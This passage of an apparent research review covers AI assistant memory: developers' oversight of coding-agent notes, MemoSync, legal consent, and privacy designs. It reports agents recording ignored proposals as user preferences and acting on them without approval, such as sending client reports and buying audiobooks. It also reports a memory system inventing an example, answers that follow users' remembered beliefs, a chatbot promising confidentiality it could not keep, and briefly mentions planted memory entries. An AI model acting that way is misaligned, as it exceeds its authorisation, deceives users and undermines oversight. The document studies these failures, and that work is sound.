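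The team interviewed this developer and 11 others for about an hour each. All 12 regularly used coding agents on several projects. Each brought a recent project and went through its conversation logs, instruction files and agent-written notes with a researcher, pointing out where they couldn't see or control the agent's memory.

Eleven of the 12 interviewees rarely read their instruction files in full as the files grew, and couldn't confirm which rules the agent followed. Eleven rarely inspected the notes the agent had written. One opened Codex's notes during the interview and found over a thousand lines, many of them about how it had carried out past tasks. Nobody maintained the memory continuously, and ten typically checked it only when something went wrong.

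Checking didn't always help, because 11 developers couldn't tell whether the agent had used, ignored or misapplied an entry. Seven had tried asking the agent to repeat what it remembered. That relies on the agent's own report, and when Jarin and colleagues asked consumer assistants a similar question, the assistants listed only some of the stored facts.

The interviews focused on problems with memory, so they probably make developers' experience look worse than it usually is. They still show that people with technical training and direct access to the files often didn't know what was in them.

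### Showing which notes are in use

Zhang and colleagues built MemoSync to make an agent's memory visible while it works. They borrow the term metamemory from psychology, where it means a person's knowledge and control of their own memory. A developer judges what a coding agent should remember, but the agent does the storing and retrieving, so the developer may not notice when what it stores or retrieves doesn't match that judgment.

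Before the agent starts on a request, MemoSync proposes new entries from the conversation. The developer accepts, edits or rejects each one and chooses whether it applies to all their work, one project or only the current session. MemoSync also flags entries that look old, duplicated or contradictory, and can adapt an entry from another project. It then lists the entries proposed for the context window, with a line on how the agent is expected to use each. The developer can add or remove entries before the agent begins.

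While the agent works, it cites the entries it is acting on. In the paper's example, a developer named Ben is adding a payment provider to an online shop. The agent cites a rule that the server must recalculate every order total, but writes that it is reading the total from the customer's request. Ben notices the contradiction, stops the agent and corrects it.

Afterwards, a separate branch of the conversation reviews the work. It gives each entry one of four verdicts: the entry shaped the result, the agent violated it, it did not apply, or it had no visible effect. This review can catch a broken rule that the agent never cited. For example, when Ben's agent enters a charge of $12.50 as 12.5, the review finds that the agent broke a rule to store prices in whole cents. Ben can then make the rule compulsory for the next request.

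A language model writes the citations and reviews, so they can be wrong. An agent could cite one entry when a different one was affecting its work, and the review might miss the error.

### Comparing MemoSync with a summary and a plain file

The team tested MemoSync with 132 people who had used AI coding tools, 44 in each of three groups. Everyone worked on two web applications, one for renting apartments and one for renting cars, with two sessions on each. The whole study took a median of 131 minutes. All three groups used Claude Code running the DeepSeek V4 Flash model.

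In the automatic group, the agent saved and revised notes without asking. Participants could read a summary written by a language model and request changes in conversation, but couldn't edit individual entries. In the plain-file group, participants and the agent could both edit a text file, MEMORY.md. The software put the whole file into the context window for every request.

After each session, participants saw every entry in the memory. They rated how well each entry matched what they wanted stored, how fully and accurately they thought the agent remembered it, and how much they thought the agent had applied it.

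| Average result | MemoSync | Automatic summary | Plain file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match between stored text and what the person wanted | 88.0% | 77.6% | 66.2% |
| Accuracy about whether the agent had the stored text | 93.6% | 87.1% | 76.2% |
| Error in judging how far the agent applied an entry, on a scale from 1 to 5 | 0.19 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| Score on the programming tasks | 59.8% | 47.7% | 51.1% |
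| Actions to inspect memory | 70.3 | 7.3 | 8.7 |
| Actions to change or approve memory | 25.3 | Fewer than 1 | Fewer than 1 |

MemoSync did better than both alternatives on all of these measures of matching, accuracy and performance, and the differences were statistically significant. Its users also inspected and changed memory far more, largely because the interface kept giving them things to review. They did not report a heavier workload, and their working time did not differ significantly.

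The figures for accuracy about the stored text are a limited measure of what people knew. Every entry on the questionnaire was in the agent's memory, so the right answer was always the highest rating, and someone who assumed that the agent remembered everything would have scored 100%. The plain-file group's lower score shows that they doubted entries the agent did have. To test what they knew, the questionnaire would also have needed some entries that weren't in the agent's memory.

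This also weakens the team's conclusion that MemoSync improved the match with people's wishes mainly by helping them know what was stored. That conclusion comes from an exploratory analysis relating two sets of ratings that the same people gave to the same entries, and someone inclined to give high ratings would have done so in both sets.

People's error in judging how fully the agent had applied an entry is better evidence about oversight, because they could guess too high or too low. Their guesses were compared with a language model's ratings of the finished code, which matched the researchers' final labels for 97.5% of a sample of 200 entries. MemoSync users' average error was about half that of the other groups, but every group's average was under half a point on the scale.

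Better memory may not explain all of MemoSync's lead on the programming tasks, because it was already ahead in the first session, when there were no earlier sessions to draw on. Zhang and colleagues suggest that choosing relevant entries helped from the first request, but MemoSync also made people check their requirements and gave them a review of the agent's work. They acknowledge that the experiment can't separate the effects of these features. The two applications were also deliberately similar, so a rule carried over by mistake would have done little harm.

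Nine other developers then used MemoSync on their own projects for a week. One wrote a paper while the agent worked, and came back to find that the review had flagged an entry the agent had ignored. With earlier tools, this developer said, "I would have just moved on and missed this deviation." Six of the nine let the agent work for longer stretches as the week went on. That saves time if the reviews are reliable, but developers who rely on them are also more likely to overlook problems the reviews don't catch.

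### When an ignored proposal becomes a preference

Being able to read a note helps only if the note is true. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established*, tested whether personal agents can distinguish arrangements users have accepted from ones the agent has only proposed. In one scenario, the assistant says that from now on it will accept invitations whenever the user's calendar is free. In one version of the conversation, the user authorises this by telling it to make that the default. In another, the user ignores the proposal and asks how to get grass stains out of jeans, so the assistant has no authorisation to make the change.

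The researchers wrote 160 scenarios and placed them in invented histories of 18 sessions, covering several months. They ran these through two personal agents, Hermes and OpenJarvis, using two models, and then examined what the agents had stored. The last column below is the product of the two before it.

| Agent and model | Ignored proposals that the agent stored | Share of those recorded as confirmed | Share of all ignored proposals recorded as confirmed |
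|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes with Qwen | 65% | 97% | 63% |
| OpenJarvis with Qwen | 41% | 98% | 40% |
| Hermes with DeepSeek | 22% | 86% | 19% |
| OpenJarvis with DeepSeek | 29% | 100% | 29% |

When the agents stored an ignored proposal, they recorded it as confirmed information or a fact about the user 86% to 100% of the time. They didn't store every ignored proposal, so they recorded 19% to 63% of all ignored proposals this way.

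OpenJarvis's figures are partly a result of its design. It extracts facts about the user and has no explicit way to record whether the user accepted a proposal, so almost anything it stores will look settled. It also stored accepted and ignored proposals at nearly the same rate. Hermes distinguished between them better, storing 89% of accepted proposals and 65% of ignored ones with Qwen, and 62% and 22% with DeepSeek.

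Memory made both agents 4 to 14 percentage points more likely to carry out ignored proposals. It also reduced unnecessary requests for confirmation by 6 to 24 points, so someone who noticed only that change could reasonably think memory had improved the agents.

One of the paper's cases, from a separate test of LangMem, a memory system for developers, shows how such a note can affect a later purchase. An assistant suggested choosing author-read audiobooks over ones read by celebrities. The user didn't respond to the suggestion and asked, "When does my passport expire?" LangMem stored the note "Prefers author-narrated audiobooks over celebrity-narrated editions", and added a false example saying that the user had chosen a particular memoir read by its author.

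When the user later asked for another audiobook, agents running on four different models all followed the note without checking. The Qwen agent said it was acting on "your preference for author narration".

A real user who disliked the purchase might believe this explanation, since few people remember everything they have told an assistant. Returning the audiobook would not remove the note. Even a user who read the note might miss the mistake, because the note is specific and plausible and includes an example. The user would have to find the original conversation to see that the preference came from the assistant.

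Giving the agent the original conversation doesn't reliably solve the problem either. In another scenario, an assistant proposed sending market reports to clients without approval, and the user ignored the proposal. All four models later sent a report without asking, even though they had the full history in their context windows.

The line between accepting and ignoring a proposal is less clear in real conversations than it was in these simulations. In a sample of 395 proposals from real chats, Chen and colleagues found that users explicitly accepted only 7%, while 41% carried on in a way that implied acceptance. An agent that recorded only explicit agreement would miss many arrangements that users were happy with, though a user who goes along with something once may not want it every time.

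### When a remembered belief changes a factual answer

An accurate note of what someone said can still lead an agent to a wrong answer. *MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies memory-induced sycophancy, in which an agent goes along with a user's remembered beliefs or preferences when it should follow the evidence. In one example, the user has previously associated Australia with Sydney and now asks for the country's capital. The answer is Canberra, but the memory makes the agent more likely to say Sydney.

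DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered 74.3% of such factual questions correctly without any history, but only between 56.3% and 63.4% with each of seven memory systems. The share of answers that followed the misleading memory rose from 18.7% without history to between 32.0% and 42.7% with the memory systems.

The researchers designed the memories to point towards wrong answers, so these figures don't estimate how often this happens in ordinary use. They also tested small or older models, and the strongest current ones may do better. But the final questions contained no hint of the user's earlier belief, so a supervisor who read only the question and the wrong answer would probably blame the model's knowledge and not think to check its memory.

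When the researchers asked the agent to reconsider by adding "Are you sure?", average scores fell in all four setups they tested. A general instruction to use memory only when appropriate helped when memories conflicted with evidence, but it made the agent worse at using preferences that did apply.

Outsiders can also plant entries in an agent's memory, and Anthropic warns that later sessions may treat them as trusted.

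### The case for readable files

The blogger Manton Reece took the opposite view in June 2026, after reviewing his ChatGPT memories. Codex and another agent, OpenClaw, store memory in Markdown, a simple text format, which he thought "makes it fairly transparent".

An agent's working notes are easier to inspect and correct than the memory of a consumer chatbot whose summary leaves things out. A developer whose agent has saved a note about payment tests could search the notes for "payment", find the line and delete it. Claude Code can also log which instruction files it loaded, when and why. On Anthropic's platform, developers can trace a memory to the agent and session that produced it and restore an earlier version, according to *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents*.

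The developers whom Zhang and colleagues interviewed mostly didn't read their memory files, even though the files were readable. One participant in the week-long trial had a file of more than 2,000 lines, which was almost impossible to review in full. In the experiment, people with a plain file were not significantly better than people with an automatic summary at judging how far the agent had applied each entry. Those with the file did score higher on the programming tasks, perhaps because it kept details that the summary lost, so files may be worth using even if they don't improve oversight.

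The experiment lasted only about two hours and didn't include ChatGPT itself. People may get to know a file better if they write most of it themselves and use it for months. Still, the evidence suggests that readable files are most useful once someone suspects that a note is causing the problem. They are much less helpful for forming that suspicion, because the agent's work doesn't show which line of the file influenced it.

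Shorter files would probably help. Anthropic recommends keeping each CLAUDE.md under 200 lines and periodically removing outdated or conflicting instructions, but none of the 12 developers had kept up that kind of maintenance.

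## Whether consent holds when people are wrong about what is kept

A company that keeps what people tell its assistant usually has some sign that they agreed, because they accepted its terms, left a setting on, or simply typed the information in. But many of them were wrong about what the assistant would keep. Whether their agreement still counts depends on what consent requires and what they got wrong.

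### What valid consent requires

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines consent as a "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous" indication of a person's wishes. Under Article 7, people can withdraw consent at any time, and withdrawing it must be as easy as giving it. Under the recitals, which guide the regulation's interpretation, people should know at least who is using their data and for what purposes. The recitals also rule out silence, inactivity and pre-ticked boxes as consent, so a memory setting that is on by default isn't evidence that anyone agreed to it.

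The GDPR requires companies to inform people clearly, but not to check that they have understood. The philosophers Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp set a higher standard in *A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (1986), which is mainly about medicine and research. For them, informed consent means intentionally authorising someone to do something, with substantial understanding and substantially free of other people's control. They distinguish this from consent that satisfies an institution's rules. A patient who signs the correct form without understanding the operation has satisfied the hospital's rules but has not really authorised the surgeon.

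Someone who tells an assistant about a diagnosis can have substantial understanding without knowing what a context window is, just as a patient can without knowing how an anaesthetic works. But they would probably need to know that the diagnosis can come up in other chats, who else might read it, and how to remove it. People in the interviews and surveys often got these points wrong.

Memory features more easily meet the requirement that consent be freely given, since people can usually turn them off and keep using the assistant. The choice is less free when one setting controls several uses of data. Gemini's memory page, for example, requires a setting that also lets Google train on the user's activity. Under the GDPR's recitals, consent is presumed not to be free if people can't agree separately to different uses of their data where separate consent would be appropriate.

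### When a company relies on something other than consent

Consent is one of six legal grounds for using personal data under the GDPR. A company might argue instead that memory is part of the service it has contracted to provide, or that it has a legitimate interest in personalising replies and this isn't outweighed by the user's interests. If either argument succeeds, the company can lawfully keep the notes without valid consent. Users can object to processing based on legitimate interests, but the rule about withdrawing consent doesn't apply.

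Users' beliefs still matter, because weighing legitimate interests includes asking what people can reasonably expect. In a December 2024 opinion on AI models, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, advised that a company can't show that people can reasonably expect a use of their data just by meeting the GDPR's transparency duties. The opinion covers developing and deploying models, not saved notes, but a company that relied on legitimate interests for its notes would face the same question.

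European rules are stricter for data about health, religion, sexual orientation and a few other subjects. A company needs both one of the six grounds and a specific exception, and for a consumer assistant the most obvious exception is the user's explicit consent. Consent therefore matters most for the notes that people are most likely to mind. The donated archives showed that ChatGPT has saved such notes.

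### Words typed under an earlier system

Suppose that in the summer of 2024 a man tells ChatGPT about his gambling debts. He knows that only saved notes carry over to new chats, and he checks that none of them mention the debts. In April 2025, ChatGPT starts drawing on his whole chat history. He understood the system correctly when he told it about the debts, and no notice at the time could have explained a feature that didn't exist yet.

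OpenAI could reply that he had agreed to a personalised service and that the new memory was a better way of providing it. Whether that reply holds depends on how broadly a company may describe a purpose. The GDPR requires purposes to be specific and explicit, and consent to one purpose doesn't cover another. Without new consent, a company can use old data for a new purpose if that purpose is compatible with the original one. To decide whether it is, the company has to consider how closely the purposes are linked, the context in which it collected the data, how sensitive the data is, the possible consequences and any safeguards.

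Some of these factors favour memory, since the same company is using the data in the same account, largely for the same person's benefit. Remembering a preference for short replies would probably be easy to justify. It is harder to justify remembering the man's debts, especially if he had kept them to a separate chat so that they wouldn't affect his other conversations.

People can sometimes consent to uses that nobody has thought of yet. Donors to tissue banks agree to future studies, and a GDPR recital accepts consent to whole areas of scientific research that follows recognised ethical standards. But those donors know their agreement is open-ended, while someone who thinks a conversation stays in its own chat has not knowingly agreed to anything open-ended.

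The problem recurs each time a synthesised memory is revised, because the revision can combine an old remark with a new one. A company can't ask for consent to every combination, but it can ask before a new feature reads old chats, or limit the feature to new chats. When Anthropic changed its training rules in 2025, it didn't apply the new rules to old chats unless the user resumed them.

In February 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, warned companies that adopting looser data practices, such as using people's data to train AI, might be unfair or deceptive if they told people only through a "surreptitious, retroactive amendment" to their policies. The warning wasn't about memory features, and OpenAI announced its 2025 change publicly, but the man with the debts could easily have missed the announcement.

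### Withdrawing from one place

Telling an assistant about an illness takes one sentence, but the woman with coeliac disease in the earlier example would have had to clear the information from five places and change a training setting to take it back. If OpenAI were relying on her consent, it would be hard to argue that withdrawing that consent was as easy as giving it.

Withdrawing consent doesn't make earlier uses of the data unlawful, and the separate right to have data erased has exceptions, including for legal claims and legal duties. Other legal processes can also override a user's choice, as when a 2025 court order required deleted ChatGPT conversations to be preserved.

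A user who mistakenly believes they have withdrawn consent may be worse off than one who knows they haven't. Someone who deletes a chat about their drinking and sees it disappear has no reason to look for a saved note, and may describe a relapse the following week, expecting to be able to delete that too. The mistake then affects their consent to everything they disclose afterwards.

In *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Chat*, a law firm's guide to AI memory, Loomba and Leong (2026) point out that the information an application saves is typically held in identifiable, searchable storage. Legally, it may therefore resemble an ordinary customer database, with duties to let people see, correct and delete their records. If saved information remains after a chat is deleted, that is usually because of how the company designed the product, since the software can delete it.

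### Conclusions the user never stated

An assistant can also store something the user never said. In one of Loomba and Leong's examples, a user with a gluten allergy asks for a bakery recommendation for a friend who loves sponge cake, and the system infers that the user is no longer allergic. The user agreed at most to let the system keep the request. They couldn't have checked the inference because they didn't know the system had made it.

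People can consent to having conclusions drawn about them. Patients describe their symptoms so that a doctor can draw conclusions, and they expect to hear them. Users of an AI assistant may not know that it draws conclusions about them, and those who do know may never see those conclusions. ChatGPT's memory summary, for example, can leave details out.

The law gives people some rights over these conclusions. As Loomba and Leong explain, the GDPR requires personal data to be accurate and lets people have errors corrected. California's main privacy law, the CCPA, also includes a right to correct and treats inferences used to profile a consumer as personal information. In 2022, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that publishing the name of someone's partner can count as processing sensitive data, because readers can infer the person's sexual orientation from it. By the same reasoning, a note that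 someone takes a particular drug could count as health data even if it doesn't name the illness. But these rights are of little use to someone who doesn't know the note exists.

Notes about other people, like those Garimella found in the donated archives, may be kept without any consent from those people, since nobody is likely to have asked them.

### A health question outside its setting

Under the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, information should flow according to the norms of the setting where people share it, so keeping it can be wrong even if they shared it willingly. A patient expects a doctor to send test results to a specialist, but not to the patient's employer. The results are equally private in both cases, but only sending them to the specialist fits the norms of medical care.

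The theory describes a flow of information by five features: the type of information, the person it is about, the sender, the recipient, and the transmission principle (the conditions under which the information is passed on). A change in any of the five can break a norm.

Suppose a woman asks an assistant whether her brother can take ibuprofen with his lithium, a drug used mainly for bipolar disorder. The assistant answers, and the system later adds an entry to its memory.

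| Feature | When she asks | After the system adds a lasting entry |
|---|---|---|
| Type of information | A question about two drugs | A health fact, or a diagnosis inferred from the drug |
| Person it is about | Her brother | Her brother, or the woman herself if the system misunderstood |
| Sender | The woman | The software that wrote the entry |
| Recipient | The assistant, for one answer | Later chats, connected apps, and anyone who sees the replies |
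| Transmission principle | Use it to answer this question | Keep it until someone removes it, and use it whenever it seems relevant |

All five features may have changed, although the woman did nothing after reading the answer. In Nissenbaum's theory, this is a reason for suspicion, but a new practice can still be justified if it serves the values of the setting better than the old one did. If the woman later asks about another painkiller for her brother, the entry could prevent a dangerous mistake. But if she asks whether to share a flat with him, an assistant that brings up bipolar disorder would be using information from a medical question for a quite different purpose.

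Contextual integrity is harder to apply to assistants than to doctors because an assistant doesn't belong to one setting. The same person may use it as a pharmacist, a colleague and a diary in a single afternoon. Each role has its own norms, and people have had only a few years to develop norms for assistants. People can use the theory to identify what changed when the question became an entry, but they may still disagree about which norm applies.

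### What ChatGPT users considered appropriate

Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, used the theory to design a survey of 300 people in the United States who used ChatGPT at least monthly. Each person read 30 short scenarios in which someone shared their ChatGPT conversations, and rated how appropriate and how concerning each scenario was, from 0 to 100. This produced 9,000 judgments. The scenarios varied in who received the conversations, where the recipient was, the purpose, and which conversations were included. They also varied in whether the user had been asked or told about the collection, whether the conversations were anonymised, and whether identifying details were removed.

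The table shows how much the average rating changed when a scenario lacked a protection. Again, "n.s." marks differences that were not statistically significant.

| Change in the scenario | Appropriateness | Concern |
|---|---|---|
| Told about the collection instead of asked for consent | −0.4 (n.s.) | +0.2 (n.s.) |
| Not told about the collection, instead of asked for consent | −4.2 | +2.4 |
| Conversations not anonymised | −1.4 | +1.1 (n.s.) |
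| Identifying details not removed | −2.0 | +2.3 |

Tran and colleagues conclude that people care most about these procedures. The procedures did matter more than the other factors, but their effects were small. The model's estimate for appropriateness was only 41 even when a hospital received anonymised conversations without identifying details and the user had been asked for consent. Without any of these three protections, it would fall to about 34. People therefore tended to consider the sharing inappropriate with or without consent.

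Telling users was about as good as asking for their consent, which might suggest that people mainly want to avoid surprises. But the scenarios said only that the user had been "asked for consent", without saying whether they agreed, so some participants may have imagined refusing.

The recipient, the purpose, the location and the type of conversation had no detectable effect, although contextual integrity would predict that at least some of them matter. Tran and colleagues suggest that people may object to sharing chatbot data whoever receives it, or that the scenarios missed the distinctions people care about. Participants may also have started skimming after reading many similar paragraphs.

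All the scenarios involved giving conversations to someone else. A separate question, closer to memory, was whether people would let chatbots use their chat history in exchange for more personalised replies. On a scale where 50 was neutral and 100 was strong agreement, the average answer was 62.9 for chat history, 34.9 for search history, 21.4 for access to their device and 16.6 for email. So people were fairly willing to let a chatbot use what they had told it, but much less willing to connect their email, which some assistants can now search.

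Participants tended to doubt that their chats with bots would stay private, with an average answer of 40.0. Although 82% rated chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive, 47% had used ChatGPT for advice about health or wellness.

### When the company that made the promises sells the chats

Information can also outlast the company that collected it. Character.AI, a service for chatting with AI characters, filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 and put its platform up for sale, including users' accounts and chats. According to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users' Private Chats* (2026), the chats came from more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. The company linked each chat to a profile, to data such as the user's internet address, and to risk scores for users it had flagged.

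*Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026) reports that the company argued its privacy policy already allowed the transfer. Most online privacy policies now contain a clause covering such transfers. But the company had also told users in the policy that "we do not sell personal information for monetary consideration". Bot Mutiny's *DOJ Trustee Office Says Privacy Ombudsman Is Needed Over Possible Sale* (2026) recounts that the US Trustee, the Justice Department office that oversees bankruptcies, called the policy "ambiguous". The office also asked for earlier versions of the policy and a record of how the company had told users about changes. Both matter for consent, since a user who joined in 2023 may have accepted different terms from one who joined in 2026.

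Some users may have relied on a chatbot's promise of confidentiality. When two consumer groups tested a Character.AI chatbot posing as a therapist, it said, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me." Jones (2026) reports this in *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data*, citing a notice that state attorneys general filed in the case. The tests can't show how many real users received such a promise or believed it. Users who believed it would have disclosed things because the product misled them, which weakens their consent more than failing to read a policy would.

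Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*, examined the first contract from the buyer, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC. It called for a court order letting the data move "without requiring any further consent of any third parties". Character.AI's promises in the contract about users' consent and privacy would expire when the sale closed, and the buyer did not commit to any privacy rules for afterwards.

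On 23 November, 42 attorneys general asked the court to reject these terms. They objected that the buyer wouldn't have to follow Character.AI's privacy policies or honour requests to delete data, and that it could pass the data on without telling users. They also pointed out that the buyer had existed only since 13 November. In October, users had no way of knowing that this buyer might have their chats in January, even if they knew which company had them then.

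Character.AI answered some of the criticism on 2 December in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Smirks and Pangs had won the auction with a bid of over $32 million. Character.AI denied that this was "a sale of user data to a data buyer", and said the data was moving so that people could keep their accounts, characters and chat histories. The accounts and data of users under 18 would not move. The statement describes the buyer as committed to Character.AI's safety and privacy standards, but doesn't mention whether the buyer must honour deletion requests. The court scheduled a hearing on the sale for 7 and 8 December.

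The company's explanation is reasonable but incomplete. Many users would be upset to lose years of conversations with a character, and a new owner can't run the service for them without the chats. California's privacy law also doesn't treat a transfer in a bankruptcy as a sale of personal information if the new owner takes over the business and uses the data consistently with the law. But the buyer could keep the service running and still ask users to accept the new owner when they next log in, then delete the chats of those who refuse or never return. Excluding minors may also miss children who registered as adults.

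When the genetic testing company 23andMe went bankrupt, the court appointed a privacy ombudsman, who recommended asking customers to opt in. The court allowed the $305 million sale anyway in June 2025 (Midpage, *Chrome Holding Co*). That buyer had at least agreed to keep and strengthen 23andMe's privacy policy. In the Character.AI case, Oregon's attorney general announced in November that a court-appointed monitor would review the proposed sale of user data (Nguyen 2026, *Keeping Kids Safe*).

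### Whether a rough idea is enough

It would be unreasonable to require users to understand an assistant in detail. People willingly use banks and cars without knowing how they work. A rough idea, such as "the company keeps what I type and the assistant may use it", could be enough for consent, especially when notices and settings are available to anyone who wants to know more.

The comparison with banks and cars covers users who don't understand the technology, but not users who misunderstand the terms of the agreement. A bank customer may not know how a payment reaches another bank, but does know what closing an account does. Users who think deleting a chat removes everything the assistant learned from it are wrong about what deleting does.

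The evidence also suggests that notices and settings don't make up for these misunderstandings. Most regular chatbot users in Grosse and Ebert's survey didn't know whether they could opt out of training, and browsers' explanations of private mode did little to help the people Wu and colleagues tested understand it.

There is better evidence that people find memory useful. Tran and colleagues' participants were fairly willing to let chatbots use their chat history, and many people in Kwesi and colleagues' survey valued a chatbot that remembered them. This suggests that many users would agree to memory if asked, which could help a company that relies on legitimate interests. But it doesn't mean that they have agreed, and it doesn't justify including the minority who would refuse.

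A rough idea of what is kept seems to be enough for some decisions. Most people in Kaleva and colleagues' interviews about reproductive health expected the company to keep copies after deletion. That is enough to decide whether to mention a miscarriage, but someone who has already mentioned it and wants it removed needs to know where the copies are.

Researchers have not directly tested how many people would choose differently if they knew what their assistant kept. Chen, Molina and colleagues' participants reported being unpleasantly surprised, but people can dislike a surprise and still leave the feature on. Farke and colleagues' participants even became less worried, on balance, after seeing their Google records. A better test would be to show people everything an assistant had stored about them, including its inferences, and then record what they deleted and which settings they changed.

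## Designs that show or limit what is kept, and how they tested

Researchers have built designs that help people understand or limit an assistant's memory before it saves anything, as it saves, when a reply uses what it saved, and when the user looks back later. Most of their tests measured whether people liked a design or felt they understood it, not whether they could correctly predict what the assistant would keep.

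### Warning people before they send

Attribution Shield, which rewrites a message before ChatGPT receives it, acts at the earliest of these moments. *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* (Hadi Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo, 2026) describes a privacy panel that acts at the same moment, added to a working copy of ChatGPT's interface. When a user pressed send, the software held the message back and checked it for names, email and postal addresses, phone numbers, social security numbers and dates of birth. If it found any, the panel opened beside the chat. The user could replace each detail with a label, a false value or something vaguer, such as a birth year instead of a full date. The panel also had shortcuts to the training opt-out and the memory switch.

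Ten computer science students used the copy for everyday tasks, such as drafting emails and summarising documents, in two sessions of about an hour. They had the ordinary interface in the first session and the panel in the second, one to four days later. The researchers didn't tell them that the study was about privacy. In the first session, they concentrated on the tasks and showed little concern for privacy. With the panel, they became more aware of what they were disclosing and of the training opt-out. They protected more of what they disclosed, sometimes by editing the text themselves, and used the opt-out more.

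Every student used the panel second, so practice may explain some of the change. The panel's task was also easy, because the researchers had planted the details it had to find. Its memory switch may also have misled the students. In the copy, turning memory off left the model with only the latest message, whereas the real ChatGPT still receives the rest of the current chat when memory is off.

A second paper by the same team, *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents* (2026), used the panel to study what people learn. Ten students, apparently the same ten, answered questions at least a week before the sessions and again at least a week after. The questions were about what counts as sensitive information, how important it is to protect it, and how users can do so in ChatGPT. None was about what ChatGPT keeps, so better answers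 wouldn't show that the students understood its memory more accurately.

### A rule chosen in advance

People can't always hold a detail back, because the assistant may need it to give useful advice. In *What should AI forget?*, Xu, Ding and colleagues (2026) studied how an assistant could use such a detail without remembering it later. They first surveyed 146 people in the United States who had told an AI something and later wished it would forget. These people described 179 incidents. Some had needed help with a relationship, their sexual health or a legal problem. Others had said more than they intended while distressed, short of sleep or intoxicated.

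The team sorted the incidents into 15 categories of information. Some, such as health, finances and religious or political beliefs, resemble the categories in privacy laws, but others, such as negative self-image, emotional vulnerability and tensions with friends or colleagues, don't. The categories also depend on the circumstances. In one of the team's examples, someone is happy for an assistant to remember that they work in tech, but not that they are looking for another job. The team surveyed only people who had wanted something forgotten, so the results can't show how common that wish is.

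Xu and colleagues then built FENCE, which applies a user's choices to every later conversation:

1. During setup, the user chooses which of the 15 categories to protect. All of them start out selected.
2. A small language model checks each message against the chosen categories.
3. If a message matches, FENCE keeps the whole conversation out of memory. It also deletes the conversation from the app after 24 hours, or after up to a week if the user prefers. The assistant still answers normally.
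4. A banner above the text box names the category. From there, the user can keep the conversation in the chat list but out of memory, or turn it back into an ordinary chat.

Fifteen people tried both FENCE and a more conventional system that let them inspect and remove memories only after it had made them. About half started with each system. Both systems came with 12 saved memories and eight old conversations. The researchers gave each person a fictional problem resembling one from their own past, and asked them to assume they didn't want the assistant to remember it.

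| Rating | Conventional system (median) | FENCE (median) | People who rated FENCE higher, the same, lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding of how memory behaved | 3.5 | 4.5 | 12, 2, 1 |
| Trust | 3 | 4 | 10, 3, 2 |
| Usability | 5.75 | 6.25 | 10, 2, 3 |
| Mental effort (lower is better) | 4 | 3 | 2, 6, 7 |

The first three differences were statistically significant, but the one for mental effort was not. The understanding rating is the most relevant, but it measures how well people felt they understood the system. The researchers didn't give participants a list of facts and ask which ones the assistant had kept. FENCE's setup also included a page explaining how protected and ordinary chats differ, so some of the improvement may have come from reading that page.

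Xu and colleagues argue that participants didn't experience the stronger protection as a loss of useful capability. But participants spent only an hour on one invented problem, which could hardly have revealed such a loss. It would come weeks later, when the assistant failed to recall something they needed.

FENCE also made mistakes. On 1,300 test messages that three researchers had labelled, its model found about 82% of the sensitive categories, and about 68% of the categories it reported were correct. Even a correct label could exclude something the user wanted remembered. One participant gave the example of a novelist, who might want the assistant to remember a character's traumatic past. The same person worried that in a long chat, one sensitive message would exclude months of unrelated work from memory.

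The protection covers only the assistant's memory and the app's chat list. Xu and colleagues did not study training, staff access or breaches of the company's servers. Users would be wrong to take "kept out of the AI's memory" to mean that no company has a copy.

### When the assistant saves something

The simplest design tells users when something is being saved. In *Privacy Control in Conversational LLM Platforms* (2026), Li, Wu and colleagues examined every privacy control they could find on six chatbot services between November 2024 and January 2025. They tried each service signed out, with a free account and with a paid one, but didn't study other users. Only ChatGPT and Gemini then had memory across chats in the usual sense, though Character.AI let people pin messages for a character to remember.

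ChatGPT displayed the same small label, "memory updated", above its reply whether it had saved, changed or forgotten a detail. Someone who had asked it to forget an address would need to open the label to check that it hadn't saved the request as a new memory. One memory could also hold several facts from the same message, so deleting it to remove one fact could remove others.

ChatGPT and Gemini also let people control memory through conversation, which Li and colleagues describe as flexible but often ambiguous. ChatGPT's settings page gave "Remember that I like concise responses" and "I just got a puppy!" as examples of how to teach it something. The second is an ordinary remark rather than an instruction, so users could learn from the page that remarks can become memories, but not which ones.

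Buttons can also be unclear or missing. All six companies promised in their policies that users could delete their data, but the researchers found no way to delete chats in the interface of one service, Pi.

An assistant could instead ask before it saves, but Kim, Famelis and Arawjo (2026) found few tools that do. In *Metaphors for Memory*, they compared what users and AI systems could do with stored memories in 15 tools. They divided some tools into parts, so they compared 22 systems in all. In 14 of these, the AI could edit memory without approval. Only three offered edits that needed the user's approval, and two of those were parts of Claude Code. The team found the tools by starting from well-known ones and following leads, so these counts don't describe the whole market.

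Asking users to approve memories before they are saved would help with false memories as well as unwanted ones. The user who never answered a suggestion about audiobooks could have rejected the note that recorded it as a preference. MemoSync, which Zhang and colleagues built for programmers, works this way, but its users were supervising an agent's work and had a reason to read each proposed entry. Someone asking for a recipe would be less willing to review them.

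### When a reply uses a memory

By the end of 2024, Gemini could show a notice beneath a reply naming the saved detail it had used. A list of saved details in the settings can't show which one affected a reply. Kim and colleagues compared 22 tools and parts of tools, and only five clearly showed users which memories the system had used.

Some evidence suggests that people like to see what a chatbot remembers. Xu and colleagues cite a pilot study in which memory raised people's opinion of a chatbot when the interface displayed what was remembered and lowered their opinion when it didn't. Their higher opinion doesn't show that they understood the chatbot better.

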